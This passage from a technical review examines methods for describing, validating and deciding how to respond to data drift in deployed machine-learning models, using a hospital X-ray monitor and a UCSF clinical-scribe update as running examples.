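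The researchers tested the ranking on 100 pairs of image sets from each of two collections. Both sets in a pair showed the same kind of object, such as cats, but differed in what appeared alongside it or in an attribute. A description counted as correct if it contained the label of either set.

With candidates built from labels alone, the first description was correct for 30% of the pairs that differed in surrounding objects, and at least one of the top five was correct for 63%. For pairs that differed in attributes, the figures were 34% and 71%. The 71% is much weaker evidence than the 63%, because there were only 14 candidates on average for attributes, compared with 66 for surrounding objects. If exactly two candidates were correct, a random choice of five would include at least one of them 60% of the time with 14 candidates, but only about 15% of the time with 66.

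Adding thousands of GPT-2 sentences to the candidate list reduced the top-five figures to 46% and 29%, or 54% and 40% if synonyms counted. A longer list can describe more kinds of change, but the correct description has to outrank more candidates. The p-values also become harder to interpret, because with 3,700 candidates and no correction, about 185 would fall below 0.05 even if nothing had changed.

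GSCLIP generates its candidates without using the images. VisDiff, a later system by Dunlap and colleagues, first captions the images and then uses GPT-4 to propose differences based on the captions. CLIP then uses the images to rank the proposals. VisDiff can therefore propose properties that are not on any prepared list, but it can miss details that the captions leave out.

*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) adapts VisDiff to street scenes. Because a street photograph may contain dozens of cars and people, the method compares cropped images of individual objects, such as pedestrians from two cities. It uses only models with downloadable weights.

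The benchmark from Truetsch and colleagues includes two harder conditions that resemble real drift. One lowers the *purity* of the sets by swapping some images between them. If every pedestrian in one set wears a hat and nobody in the other does, a purity of 0.2 changes the shares wearing hats to 60% and 40%. The other condition is *sparsity*, where the property is rare even in the set where it is more common. Their example is a new fashion for pink cars when most cars are still other colours. A describer that works only on clean sets would miss most of the changes in this hospital example, including the rise in devices.

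### A histogram of the most important concepts

A description can also be a chart. Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, start from a known or estimated change point and summarise what differs on either side of it:

1. Use a pretrained network to turn the images into embeddings with no negative values.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether an image comes from before or after the change.
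3. Cut the images into patches and extract ten concepts from each phase by non-negative matrix factorisation.
4. Mask the concepts in each image and measure how much the classifier's prediction varies, which shows how important each concept is.
5. For each phase, plot the share of images in which each concept is the most important one.

The factorisation in step 3 takes a matrix A, with one row for each patch embedding, and finds matrices U and V that minimise

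‖A − UVᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or V.

Each column of V is a concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each patch. Because no entry is negative, the concepts add up to an embedding without cancelling each other, so they tend to resemble parts of the image.

The histogram also defines a simple model, which finds an image's most important concept and predicts the phase (before or after the change) in which that concept is more often the most important. Roberts and colleagues tested this model on simulated streams of 500 images, with 50 random assignments of classes to the phase before, the phase after or both.

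| Images | Accuracy of full classifier | Accuracy of one-concept model | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.815 | 0.788 | 83% |
| Wolves and foxes | 0.790 | 0.772 | 85% |

Reducing each image to one concept therefore lost only two or three percentage points of accuracy. The full classifier's accuracy was probably close to the best possible. If a third of the images belong to classes that appear in both phases, a classifier can only guess the phase of those images, which limits accuracy to about 83%. However, the paper mentions no separate test images, so some of the accuracy may come from overfitting.

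The one-concept model needs the full classifier to determine which concept is most important, so it doesn't replace that classifier. Its histogram also differs from a chart of concept frequencies, because a concept could appear in every image and never be the most important one.

A person still has to name the concepts. In one example, the histogram showed numbered concepts beside image patches, which the researchers recognised as features such as the body of a red wolf and the fur of an arctic fox. Those animals appeared only before the change. Naming animal features is easy, but a hospital would need a radiologist to interpret patches of X-rays. The method also extracts concepts separately from the data before and after the change, so it can produce two versions of the same concept and make an unchanged property look new.

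### Comparing datasets with sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders can supply thousands of named concepts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass each text through the open-weight language model Llama 3.3 70B and record which of about 61,500 labelled features are active anywhere in the text. They subtract each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other. For unlabelled datasets, a language model then writes new labels for up to 200 features with the largest differences and combines them into at most ten descriptions.

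The researchers first tested the features on two kinds of text with known differences: film descriptions from different genres, and chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones, such as "friendly and personable". GPT-5 scored how well the five features with the largest differences matched the known difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 for an unrelated one.

The features scored an average of 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. A simple baseline, in which GPT-5 received both datasets and described the main difference in a sentence, scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. The features were clearly worse on genres and about equal on tones.

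Jiang and colleagues report that their method costs two to eight times less than using language models alone. This figure comes from different experiments, which compared the answers of several chatbots or of one chatbot under different instructions. The language-model baselines listed differences between individual answers, then summarised or clustered them.

| Comparison | Autoencoder | Summaries | Clusters |
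|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot with nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Two chatbots | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Special instructions with default | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The table counts tokens, whose prices may differ because the methods use different models. The saving was largest in the first row, where the autoencoder could reuse the features it had already computed for each chatbot. A monitor could get the same benefit by storing the features of its reference data. The comparison omits the simple GPT-5 baseline from the tests with known differences, so that baseline's relative token use is unclear.

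In the chatbot comparisons, the autoencoder's descriptions also identified larger average differences in frequency than the baselines did. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that the method had less of an advantage over an improved language-model baseline. Across three pairs of models, the two methods produced similarly accurate descriptions.

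The autoencoder's descriptions were more specific. A newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the older one. The autoencoder method described the change as more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that form a table in plain text, while the baseline described it as more tables. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Most people would find "more tables" more useful, although the more specific description could help an engineer looking for a formatting fault.

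### Customer requests and other tools

*Reliable and Interpretable Drift Detection in Streams of Short Texts* (Rabinovich, Vetzler and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage system for companies that run virtual assistants. Customers' requests are hard to analyse individually because most contain fewer than five words. The system trains an autoencoder on reference requests and measures the cosine distance between each new request's embedding and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This distance tends to be larger for unfamiliar requests. After detecting a change, the system groups the unusual requests so that a person can see what customers have started asking about.

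This design ties the description closely to the alarm, because the grouped requests are the ones that raised the distance. However, it can miss a large increase in a familiar type of request, because those requests may be no harder to reconstruct than before. For example, it may not detect a doubling in the number of customers asking to reset a password.

Rabinovich and colleagues report that the system was effective in several customer deployments. Their published evaluation uses simulated requests in four conditions. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023) lists these as gradual drift, abrupt drift, no drift and a short-lived anomaly. The last two are useful because they test whether a system avoids reporting a change when there is no lasting one.

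Other tools show people examples as well as summaries. *DetAIL* (2022) detects drift in text and then offers explanations for individual samples and for the whole dataset. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, assembled a toolbox for several kinds of data:

- For images, sound and medical signals, it finds *prototypes*, or typical examples, that are more common in one dataset than the other.
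- For tables, it finds the rows that a team would have to remove to make the same columns equally important for prediction in both datasets.
- For text, a language model creates readable attributes, and the toolbox compares the datasets on those.

Prototypes could help when a change is easy to see but hard to put into words, such as a faint grid from a new scanner. The method for tables needs the correct answer for each row, so a hospital still waiting for diagnoses could not use it to explain a recent alarm.

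### Checking a description on new data

The images that raised an alarm are poor evidence for a description chosen by looking at them. Suppose MMD raises a false alarm on 400 old images and 400 new ones, and the second stage checks 60 independent concepts, each with a true frequency of 10% in both sets. By chance, the concept with the largest rise will typically appear about five percentage points more common in the new images. An ordinary two-proportion test on the same images would give it a p-value of about 0.02.

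Correcting for 60 tests would remove much of this problem, but the alarm also introduces bias because the team is looking at images selected for being unusual. In the idealised example with 100 independent concepts, when the sum-of-squares test gives a false alarm, each concept has an 8% to 9% chance of crossing its own 5% threshold on the same data.

Holding back half of the images from the proposer isn't enough if the detector has already used them. It is better to write down the descriptions and then test them on the next batch, using different reference images. If the alarm was false, each description has a 5% chance of passing a 5% test. If the change is real and lasting, the next batch should show it too, but a short-lived change may be over by then. To confirm a short-lived change, the team would have to keep part of every batch away from the detector, which lowers the detector's power.

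Testing the descriptions on new images also requires a smaller correction for multiple comparisons. If the hospital tests five descriptions, it needs about 1,020 images in each sample for 80% power to confirm a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of images with devices. A monitor that tests 100 concepts needs 1,633. The correction doesn't have to count descriptions that the proposer considered and rejected, because they don't affect the new images.

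*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of two versions of a language model, which is statistically similar to comparing old and new inputs. It uses one set of prompts to propose descriptions of the differences and another to test them. All answers to a prompt stay in the same set, so very similar answers cannot end up in both.

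For the test, a language model received a description and one answer, without a label showing which version had produced it, and scored how well the answer fitted each version. A rank test then checked whether the scores separated the two versions, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the descriptions. Proposing and testing each description cost about $0.09.

The check rejected descriptions when there was little to describe. In one case, the second version of the model had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On prompts about personality and values, the system proposed 135 differences, and none passed the check. On prompts to complete factual sentences, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, so the check could still find side effects.

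If a verifier misreads images from a new scanner, it will make the same mistakes every week, so new data cannot correct it. A person therefore still has to look at some of the images.

### True descriptions that do not explain the alarm

An accurate description may still name a change that did not cause the alarm. Suppose the hospital replaces a scanner and opens a cardiac ward in the same month. The new scanner slightly alters every embedding and triggers the MMD test. The describer reports that the share of images showing devices has risen from 10% to 15%, which is true and is confirmed on new images. The department attributes the alarm to the new ward and never checks how the deployed model performs on images from the new scanner.

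Pope and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is a common problem. They gave one version of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a particular persona, then looked for differences on unrelated topics. Nearly all the proposed descriptions passed the test on new prompts, but only about 65% identified the persona. Most of the rest described related but less specific traits. The researchers stress that a description can pass validation without accurately describing the cause.

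Kempf and colleagues found a more extreme case in a model trained to assume that its user was female. Both the autoencoder and the language-model baseline missed this assumption and instead reported shorter, less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the training. The assumption rarely affected answers to the study's prompts, so there was little for either method to detect.

A team can test whether a description accounts for an alarm by removing the described difference and running the detector again. If 60 of 400 new images show a device, removing 22 of those 60 at random brings the share back to about 10%. The team can then compare the new MMD with the MMD after removing 22 images at random from the whole batch. If the two are nearly the same, the devices explain little of the alarm and the team should look for another cause. If the MMD is much lower after removing device images,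 that would suggest the devices contribute to the alarm but not prove it, because images with devices may also differ in other ways, such as coming more often from a portable scanner.

Finding the source of a change requires information about the system as well as the data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a proposal by Leest and colleagues in which a team draws a causal map of the environment, the model and the software around it. After an alarm, the method assigns each part of the map a share of the change. This could help distinguish a fault in reading files from a seasonal change in patients, but only if the team has included both on the map.

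## Deciding whether a detected change calls for intervention

A hospital that has confirmed a rise in implanted devices on its X-rays still has to decide what to do. Drift detectors test only whether the inputs changed. The hospital also needs to know whether the change makes its deployed model perform worse and which response, if any, is worthwhile.

### One alarm, five responses

Suppose the deployed model detects pneumonia, and a concept monitor reports that the share of images with a device has risen from 10% to 15%. At least five situations could cause this alarm.

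| What the team finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| A cardiac ward has opened, and the model is as accurate on images with devices as on others | Nothing, apart from updating the reference data |
| A software fault sends intensive-care images to the model twice | Repair the data feed |
| Many patients have a new type of pacemaker, and nobody knows how well the model copes with it | Label a sample of images |
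| Labels show that the model misses some pneumonia behind the new pacemaker, but radiologists still read every image | Retrain the model |
| The model misses the same cases, and it signs off normal images without a radiologist | Suspend the model, at least for images with devices |

The concept frequency is the same in all five cases, so it cannot determine the response, but it does help the team decide what to investigate. They can check for duplicates among the images that show devices, ask the cardiac ward about its patients, and consult a dated list of new scanners, software updates and changes in procedure.

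A named concept also lets the hospital suspend the model for only some images, by sending those with a device to a radiologist and letting the model handle the rest. A distance between embeddings doesn't define such a group. However, an extractor with a sensitivity of 0.80 would miss a fifth of the images with devices, and the model would still handle those.

### Estimating harm before new labels arrive

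If the hospital has labels for its reference images, it can estimate how much a change in one concept should affect accuracy. Let A₁ be the model's accuracy on images with the concept, A₀ its accuracy on the others, and p the concept frequency. Overall accuracy is pA₁ + (1 − p)A₀, so when p changes,

change in accuracy = (p_new − p_old) × (A₁ − A₀).

Suppose the model is right on 80% of images with a device and 95% of the rest. If the share of images with a device rises from 10% to 15%, overall accuracy falls by 0.75 percentage points, from 93.5% to 92.75%. The hospital might reasonably tolerate such a small drop. An embedding monitor doesn't allow such a simple calculation.

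The estimate assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same. If the new pacemaker reduces accuracy on images with devices to 50%, overall accuracy falls to 88.25%, a loss of 5.25 points. The concept frequency is 15% in both cases, so only new labels can distinguish them. Labels are also the only way to measure the effect of a new criterion for pneumonia, because it leaves the images unchanged.

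Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of its answers on 100 images, the tool estimates that about 90 of them are right. This works if the probabilities are well calibrated, but Solozobov points out that a change in the relation between inputs and labels damages calibration. The tool then typically overestimates performance when an accurate estimate matters most.

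Besides waiting for labels, banks have to validate a replacement model before deploying it, and Solozobov notes that confirming a suspected problem can take more than six months. He proposes scoring the available evidence on its completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness to judge whether it is good enough to support decisions. In his simulation, the score after 60 days without labels was 0.418 with no drift and 0.242 when the relation between inputs and labels had changed. But he has not tested which scores should lead a bank to continue, escalate or intervene.

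### When intervention is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the cost of intervening with the expected cost of leaving the model alone. Let q be the probability that the drift behind an alarm is harmful, C the cost of an intervention, and L the loss if harmful drift continues. If the intervention would prevent the whole loss, the team should intervene when

q × L > C, or equivalently q > C / L.

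Suppose, for illustration, that suspending the model for a month costs $40,000 in extra reading time, while a month of harmful drift costs $400,000 in missed and delayed diagnoses. The hospital should then suspend the model when q exceeds 10%. A hospital may find it hard to price a missed diagnosis, but to choose between suspending and doing nothing, it needs only the ratio of the two costs.

A third option is to label a random sample of images first. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a sample of 800 will include about 80 cases. That is enough for the hospital to detect a fall in the model's sensitivity from 90% to 80% about nine times in ten, with a 10% risk of wrongly concluding that sensitivity has fallen. At $10 an image, the sample costs $8,000. The table gives the expected cost of each option when q is 5%, ignoring any harm that occurs while radiologists label the images.

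| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the model running | $20,000 |
| Suspend it immediately | $40,000 |
| Label a sample, then suspend the model if sensitivity appears to have fallen | $15,600 |

Labelling costs $8,000 for labels, $1,800 for justified suspensions, $2,000 for harm that the sample misses and $3,800 for unnecessary suspensions. With these prices, labelling is the cheapest response when q is between about 4% and 39%. The hospital should do nothing below that range and suspend the model without waiting for labels above it.

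The same calculation shows when a readable alarm is worth paying for. Suppose the concept names let the team sort alarms into two equal groups, one with a 1% chance of harm and the other with a 9% chance. The team can ignore the low-risk alarms, at an expected cost of $4,000 each, and label a sample for each high-risk alarm, at an expected cost of $18,480. The average cost per alarm falls from $15,600 to $11,240.

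If the names only separate the alarms into one group with a 4% chance of harm and another with a 6% chance, the team should label a sample for an alarm from either group, so knowing the names saves nothing. The names would still help if they pointed to a cheap repair, such as fixing a data feed. But if a misleading name led the team to ignore an alarm with a 9% chance of harm, the expected cost would be $36,000, about twice the cost of labelling.

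### How false alarms add up

The probability that an alarm signals harm depends heavily on how many false alarms the monitors raise. Suppose a service receives 200 inputs a day and runs one monitor with an average run length of 1,000 inputs. If nothing changes, the monitor raises a false alarm about every five days. Twenty such monitors, one per concept, raise about four a day. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, someone spends two hours a day on false alarms.

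Over a year, that is about 1,460 false alarms. If the inputs really change four times a year and one of those changes is harmful, fewer than one alarm in a thousand comes from a harmful change. Under the cost rule above, the team should ignore them all, so people who stop responding to such a system may be acting sensibly.

To limit false alarms to one a month across all twenty monitors, the service would have to set each monitor's average run length to 120,000 inputs. It would then get about 12 false alarms and four real ones a year, and the chance that an alarm signals harm would be about 6%, enough to justify labelling a sample. The stricter setting delays detection only slightly in this case. A betting monitor that has found the right concept would need about 400 more inputs, or two more days, to detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

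Combining several kinds of monitor makes the problem worse if any one of them can raise an alarm. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) combines a drift detector, a confidence-based performance estimate, and two methods that rank the model's most important features. An alert from any of these flags the model for an audit. In tests on tabular data with injected or natural drift, the system flagged the model in all 22 cases.

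Several of those audits would have found little wrong. When the researchers added one kind of noise to household spending data, a random forest's AUROC fell only from 87.00 to 86.99 on a 100-point scale, but the system still raised an alert. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on detecting real drift and may have increased false alarms and alert fatigue. They suggest also testing cases that should not trigger an alert, to show how often the system prompts an audit when nothing has changed.

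### Whether the change affects what the model uses

One way to filter out irrelevant alarms is to check whether the drift involves features that the model relies on. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, do this with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature j is

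a_j × (x_j − μ_j),

where a_j is the model's weight for the feature, x_j is its value and μ_j is its average. If the weight is zero, the feature contributes nothing, however much its value changes.

The explanation shift detector computes each feature's contribution to the model's output for reference and new inputs. A classifier then tries to distinguish the two sets using these contributions instead of the raw inputs. If it succeeds, the detector reports an explanation shift. The classifier's weights indicate which features' effects on the model have changed.

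In one test, the label depended on two features, and the researchers shifted a third that had no influence on it. With 50,000 samples, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the shift in the inputs, but not in the contributions or the predictions. In another test, the model used the product of two features, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's distribution stayed the same. Tests on the separate inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Tests on the contributions can therefore ignore an irrelevant change and detect a change in how features combine, which separate concept frequencies would miss.

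For example, researchers trained a model on 2014 US census data from California to predict whether a person's commute took longer than 20 minutes. They then applied it to 2018 data from states across the US and Puerto Rico. The contributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status was the feature most responsible for the difference.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares explanation shift with other detectors by measuring how steadily each one's score rises as drift increases. When the drift was a growing correlation between two features, explanation shift's score had a 0.99 correlation with the amount of drift. A classifier trained on the inputs reached only 0.18, but a distance between old and new predictions reached 0.97. When a new social group made up a growing share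 of the data, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the inputs did as well as explanation shift. A steadily rising score is useful, but this comparison doesn't measure detection power or false alarms.

Explanation shift can also raise an alarm when the model is still working correctly. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the target is the sum of two features plus noise, and the model adds the two features. At first, one feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and then the ranges swap. Each feature's contribution to the prediction changes, but the model still gives the right sum.

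The method can also miss a harmful change. If a model ignores a feature that it should use, a change in that feature can increase the model's errors without affecting any contribution. For example, a model that ignores age might be well calibrated for the original patients but underestimate disease once most patients are elderly. Mougan Navarro states that the method cannot predict a loss of performance or detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. It is also unclear whether the method would work on images and text.

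A hospital could apply the idea directly to a model that makes its final prediction from concept scores. If that model is linear, a concept with a large weight would deserve quick attention when its frequency changes, while one with a weight of zero would be less urgent. Most deployed models don't work this way, so the hospital would need another way to measure how much each concept affects the predictions.

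Cruder summaries of the contributions can miss serious harm. Zafar and colleagues added noise to age and race in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether US defendants will reoffend, and compared the two groups' error rates.

| Group | False positives before drift | After weak drift | After strong drift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.8% | 44.5% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
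| Privileged | 10.2% | 13.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Strong drift lowered accuracy by only about four points in each group, but it nearly doubled the protected group's false positive rate. Among people in that group who did not reoffend, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for about seven in ten. The researchers report that the ranking of features by average Shapley value stayed largely stable. Age was not among the top five before or after the change.

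This finding is a good reason not to treat stable explanations as evidence that a model is safe. It is weaker evidence against using explanation shift as a monitoring method, because Zafar and colleagues checked only which features ranked highest and in what order. Mougan and colleagues compare the full distribution of contributions, which can change even when the ranking does not. But neither method can measure false positives in each group without labels.

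### What a sample of labels adds

With labels, a team can test directly for a change in the model's performance. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, developed a test that also identifies the features involved. Let R(S) be the model's average loss when it sees only the features in a set S and all others are set to zero. Adding feature k to the set reduces the loss by

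R(S) − R(S with k).

The test computes this reduction on old and new data for many sets of features. It raises an alarm if the reduction for any feature has changed by more than random reshuffling of the data would explain. Using many sets lets it detect changes in how features work together.

In one artificial dataset, the label was initially positive if exactly one of two features was present, or if a third feature was present. After the change, the second feature no longer mattered. The test identified the features involved every time, while two readable tests that looked only at the inputs identified none of them.

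Panda and colleagues also tried the method on emails that users had marked as interesting or not. The users were interested in space for the first 400 emails and in medicine for the next 400. The test picked out words related to both topics, while one of the input tests picked out words about baseball. The words about space and medicine would be more useful to a person deciding what to do, although this is only one example with an obvious change.

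On five real datasets, both input tests raised an alarm at every new window of data. Panda and colleagues argue that such tests can be set off by benign drift. This is plausible, but the datasets don't record when harmful changes occurred, so the alarms can't be checked against them. Some alarms may also have come from dependence between neighbouring records. Electricity data from one hour usually resembles data from the next, which violates the independence assumption of many standard tests.

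The researchers retrained the model after each alarm and measured its average accuracy. On electricity data, retraining on their test's alarms gave 77.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the best alternative. On airline data, it gave 57.2%, below the 59.7% of one detector that doesn't identify which features drifted. These averages don't account for the resources that retraining uses, so a detector could score well just by triggering retraining more often.

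With the default settings, each comparison uses 200 labelled new inputs, which is about two days of X-rays at the hospital. The test is therefore practical for occasional checks after an alarm, but running it continuously would require a lot of labelling. A named concept could make the checks more efficient. Only about 30 of 200 random images would show a device, so the team could measure accuracy on images with devices much more precisely by choosing 200 in which the extractor found one. The team would still need some random images to estimate overall accuracy and catch problems unrelated to devices.

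### Causal explanations of drift

Several concepts often change at once because one affects the others. Suppose a device appears in 30% of inpatients' X-rays and 5% of outpatients'. If the share of X-rays that come from inpatients rises from 20% to 40%, the share that show a device rises from 10% to 15%, even though devices are no more common within either group. A concept monitor may report both changes, but the hospital needs to investigate only the mix of patients.

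Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, try to separate direct changes from their consequences. Their method adds the time of each observation to the data as a variable. A causal discovery algorithm then tests which variables remain related after accounting for others, and draws arrows from causes to effects. The explanation is the set of features with an arrow directly from time. In the hospital example, arrows should run from time to inpatient status and from inpatient status to devices, but not from time to devices.

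The researchers prove that, if the causal graph is correct, these directly affected features are the smallest set whose behaviour must change to reproduce the data from an earlier period. An intervention may also need to consider their other causes. For example, if a school support programme begins to enrol girls, reversing the drift means changing how enrolment depends on sex, not changing the number of girls.

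The researchers tested the method on data generated from models of two real datasets, one on adults' incomes and one on school students. They simulated four scenarios with sudden changes, running each ten times. When women became more likely to work in science and technology, the algorithm drew an arrow from time to occupation in nine runs. When inflation raised three monetary variables, the algorithm linked all three directly to time in eight runs. When the school support programme began to enrol girls, the algorithm identified enrolment as the only directly affected feature in all ten runs.

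The algorithm got much of the rest of the graph wrong. On unchanged student data, it found only eight of the 26 true arrows with the right direction. But it never linked time to an unrelated feature in the drift scenarios, which is encouraging because it suggests that a team may be able to locate a strong change without understanding the whole system.

Real hospital data would be harder to analyse. If the records omit inpatient status, the algorithm cannot identify it as the source of the change and may draw an arrow from time to devices instead. Errors in reading concepts can have the same effect. Suppose an extractor detects inpatient status with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. As inpatients become more common, more of the people it labels as inpatients are labelled correctly. The share of that labelled group with devices then rises from 25% to about 28%, and with enough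 data the algorithm would wrongly report that time affects devices directly.

Komnick and colleagues describe their explanations as "truly actionable", but they define this mathematically as identifying changes that would reverse the drift. A hospital may not want to reverse it. If opening a cardiac ward changed the mix of images, closing the ward would restore the old mix, but adapting the model would make more sense. A causal explanation can show the hospital what to investigate, but the hospital still needs labels, and must compare the consequences of acting and not acting, before it can decide whether to intervene.

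### An update to an AI scribe at UCSF

The most informative real-world example comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where rheumatologists use an AI scribe to draft clinical notes. Zhou and colleagues worked with the university's AI operations team to monitor how doctors edited the drafts. On 25 February 2026, the vendor updated the scribe to improve its performance in rheumatology. The vendor disclosed the date of the update but not what had changed.

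The data came from the section of each note on the history of the patient's current illness. The researchers had 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. For each note, they recorded the words the doctor deleted, inserted or replaced in the draft, with three words of context on either side.

The monitored stream therefore consisted of doctors' edits to the scribe's output. This differs from input drift as defined here, because the scribe's inputs, the conversations between doctors and patients, may not have changed. Edits are more useful for judging harm in one respect, since they give some feedback about quality by showing where a doctor wanted something different from the draft. The feedback is imperfect, because doctors may also edit less if they come to trust the scribe too much and stop checking its work.

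To compare monitors, the researchers built streams of 100 notes from before the update followed by 150 from after it, with another 30 earlier notes for calibration. They drew the notes at random from each period so they could repeat the comparison. However, all the streams came from the same update, and random sampling removed any gradual change as doctors adapted to it.

All the monitors that learned from the stream detected the change much faster than those with fixed measures. The embedding monitor and the ensemble, which combines embeddings with concepts, were the fastest, while the sparse autoencoder and the concept monitor were slower. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the update, which changed the overall structure of the drafts and made them more concise.

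The questions showed much more clearly what had changed. The table lists some of the questions the concept monitor was using at the end of a stream, with the share of notes for which the language model answered yes.

| Question, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Does the draft contain unnecessary non-clinical information? | 93% | 60% |
| Does the edit remove redundant or unnecessary sections? | 86% | 54% |
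| Does the edit restructure the note and remove introductory sentences or sections? | 85% | 61% |
| Is medication, treatment or procedure information missing or wrong in the draft? | 59% | 43% |
| Does the edit correct or improve diagnostic information? | 38% | 59% |
| Does the edit correct inaccurate information, such as medication orders or clinician names? | 54% | 74% |

The first four rows suggest an improvement. The drafts contained less unnecessary material, and doctors spent less effort removing it. This agrees with feedback from rheumatologists, many of whom said the update improved the notes' structure, reduced unnecessary information and made medication details more precise.

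The last two rows are less reassuring. Corrections of diagnostic and other inaccurate information became more common, a change that an embedding distance could not have identified. The new drafts may have contained more errors, or doctors may have had more time to correct the substance once they no longer had to delete so much text. The language model may also have detected the corrections more easily when there were fewer deletions around them. The frequencies don't distinguish between these explanations, so someone would have to compare a sample of drafts with what was said in the consultations.

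The numbers probably overstate some of the changes, because the monitor chose questions whose answers had changed in the same data. Averages across all 18 streams give a more cautious summary. The monitor ended with 72 questions, many of them variations on the same idea. The average frequency of the 46 questions about unneeded content fell from 79% to 60%. The average for the 21 about clinical corrections rose only from 56% to 61%, partly because some were about errors in the draft and others about improvements to it. The average for the remaining five, about corrections to non-clinical details, rose from 51% to 67%.

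The researchers used a language model to sort the questions into these themes. They based two of the themes on the vendor's stated purpose and on doctors' reports of editing less. The match between the themes and the doctors' feedback is therefore not fully independent evidence, though the wording of the original questions also supports the match.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the operations team found the concept monitor "more actionable" because it suggested future improvements and revealed unexpected effects of the update. The team's opinion deserves some weight because its members do this work, but they were working with the researchers and already knew about the update. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers collected that opinion, and it doesn't report any decision that changed because of the concepts. The concept monitor may well have been more useful despite being slower,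 but this case alone isn't enough to show that it led to better decisions.

The case suggests that the team could use the ensemble for a fast alarm, then read the concepts to decide what to check. If the only change were a fall in unnecessary text, the team could leave the scribe as it is. A rise in corrections to medication orders would justify reviewing a sample of notes, and evidence of new, dangerous errors would justify asking the vendor to restore the old version.

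### Evidence about people's decisions

The studies in this section provide only indirect evidence that readable explanations help people respond to drift. Panda and colleagues and Komnick and colleagues checked whether their methods identified the right features, mostly in artificial data. Mougan and colleagues tested whether explanations were sensitive to changes that affect a model. These three groups did not compare the decisions people made with and without an explanation, and neither did Zafar and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues.

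A controlled comparison would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could collect past alarms for which they know whether the change harmed the model. Half of the participants would see only the size of the change and a p-value, and the other half would also see the concepts. Each participant would choose whether to ignore the alarm, check the data feed, label a sample, retrain the model or suspend it. The researchers could then score each choice by its consequences, since ignoring a harmful change and investigating a harmless one are not equally serious mistakes.

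The cases would need to include false alarms and inaccurate explanations. A study that showed only correct explanations would measure their benefit but not the risk that a wrong one misleads people.

The study would also need about 356 decisions in each group for 80% power at the 5% level, if concepts raised the share of correct choices from 60% to 70%. If each person handled ten alarms, each group would need at least 36 people, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Few hospitals have that many people responsible for monitoring AI, so several hospitals would have to take part.
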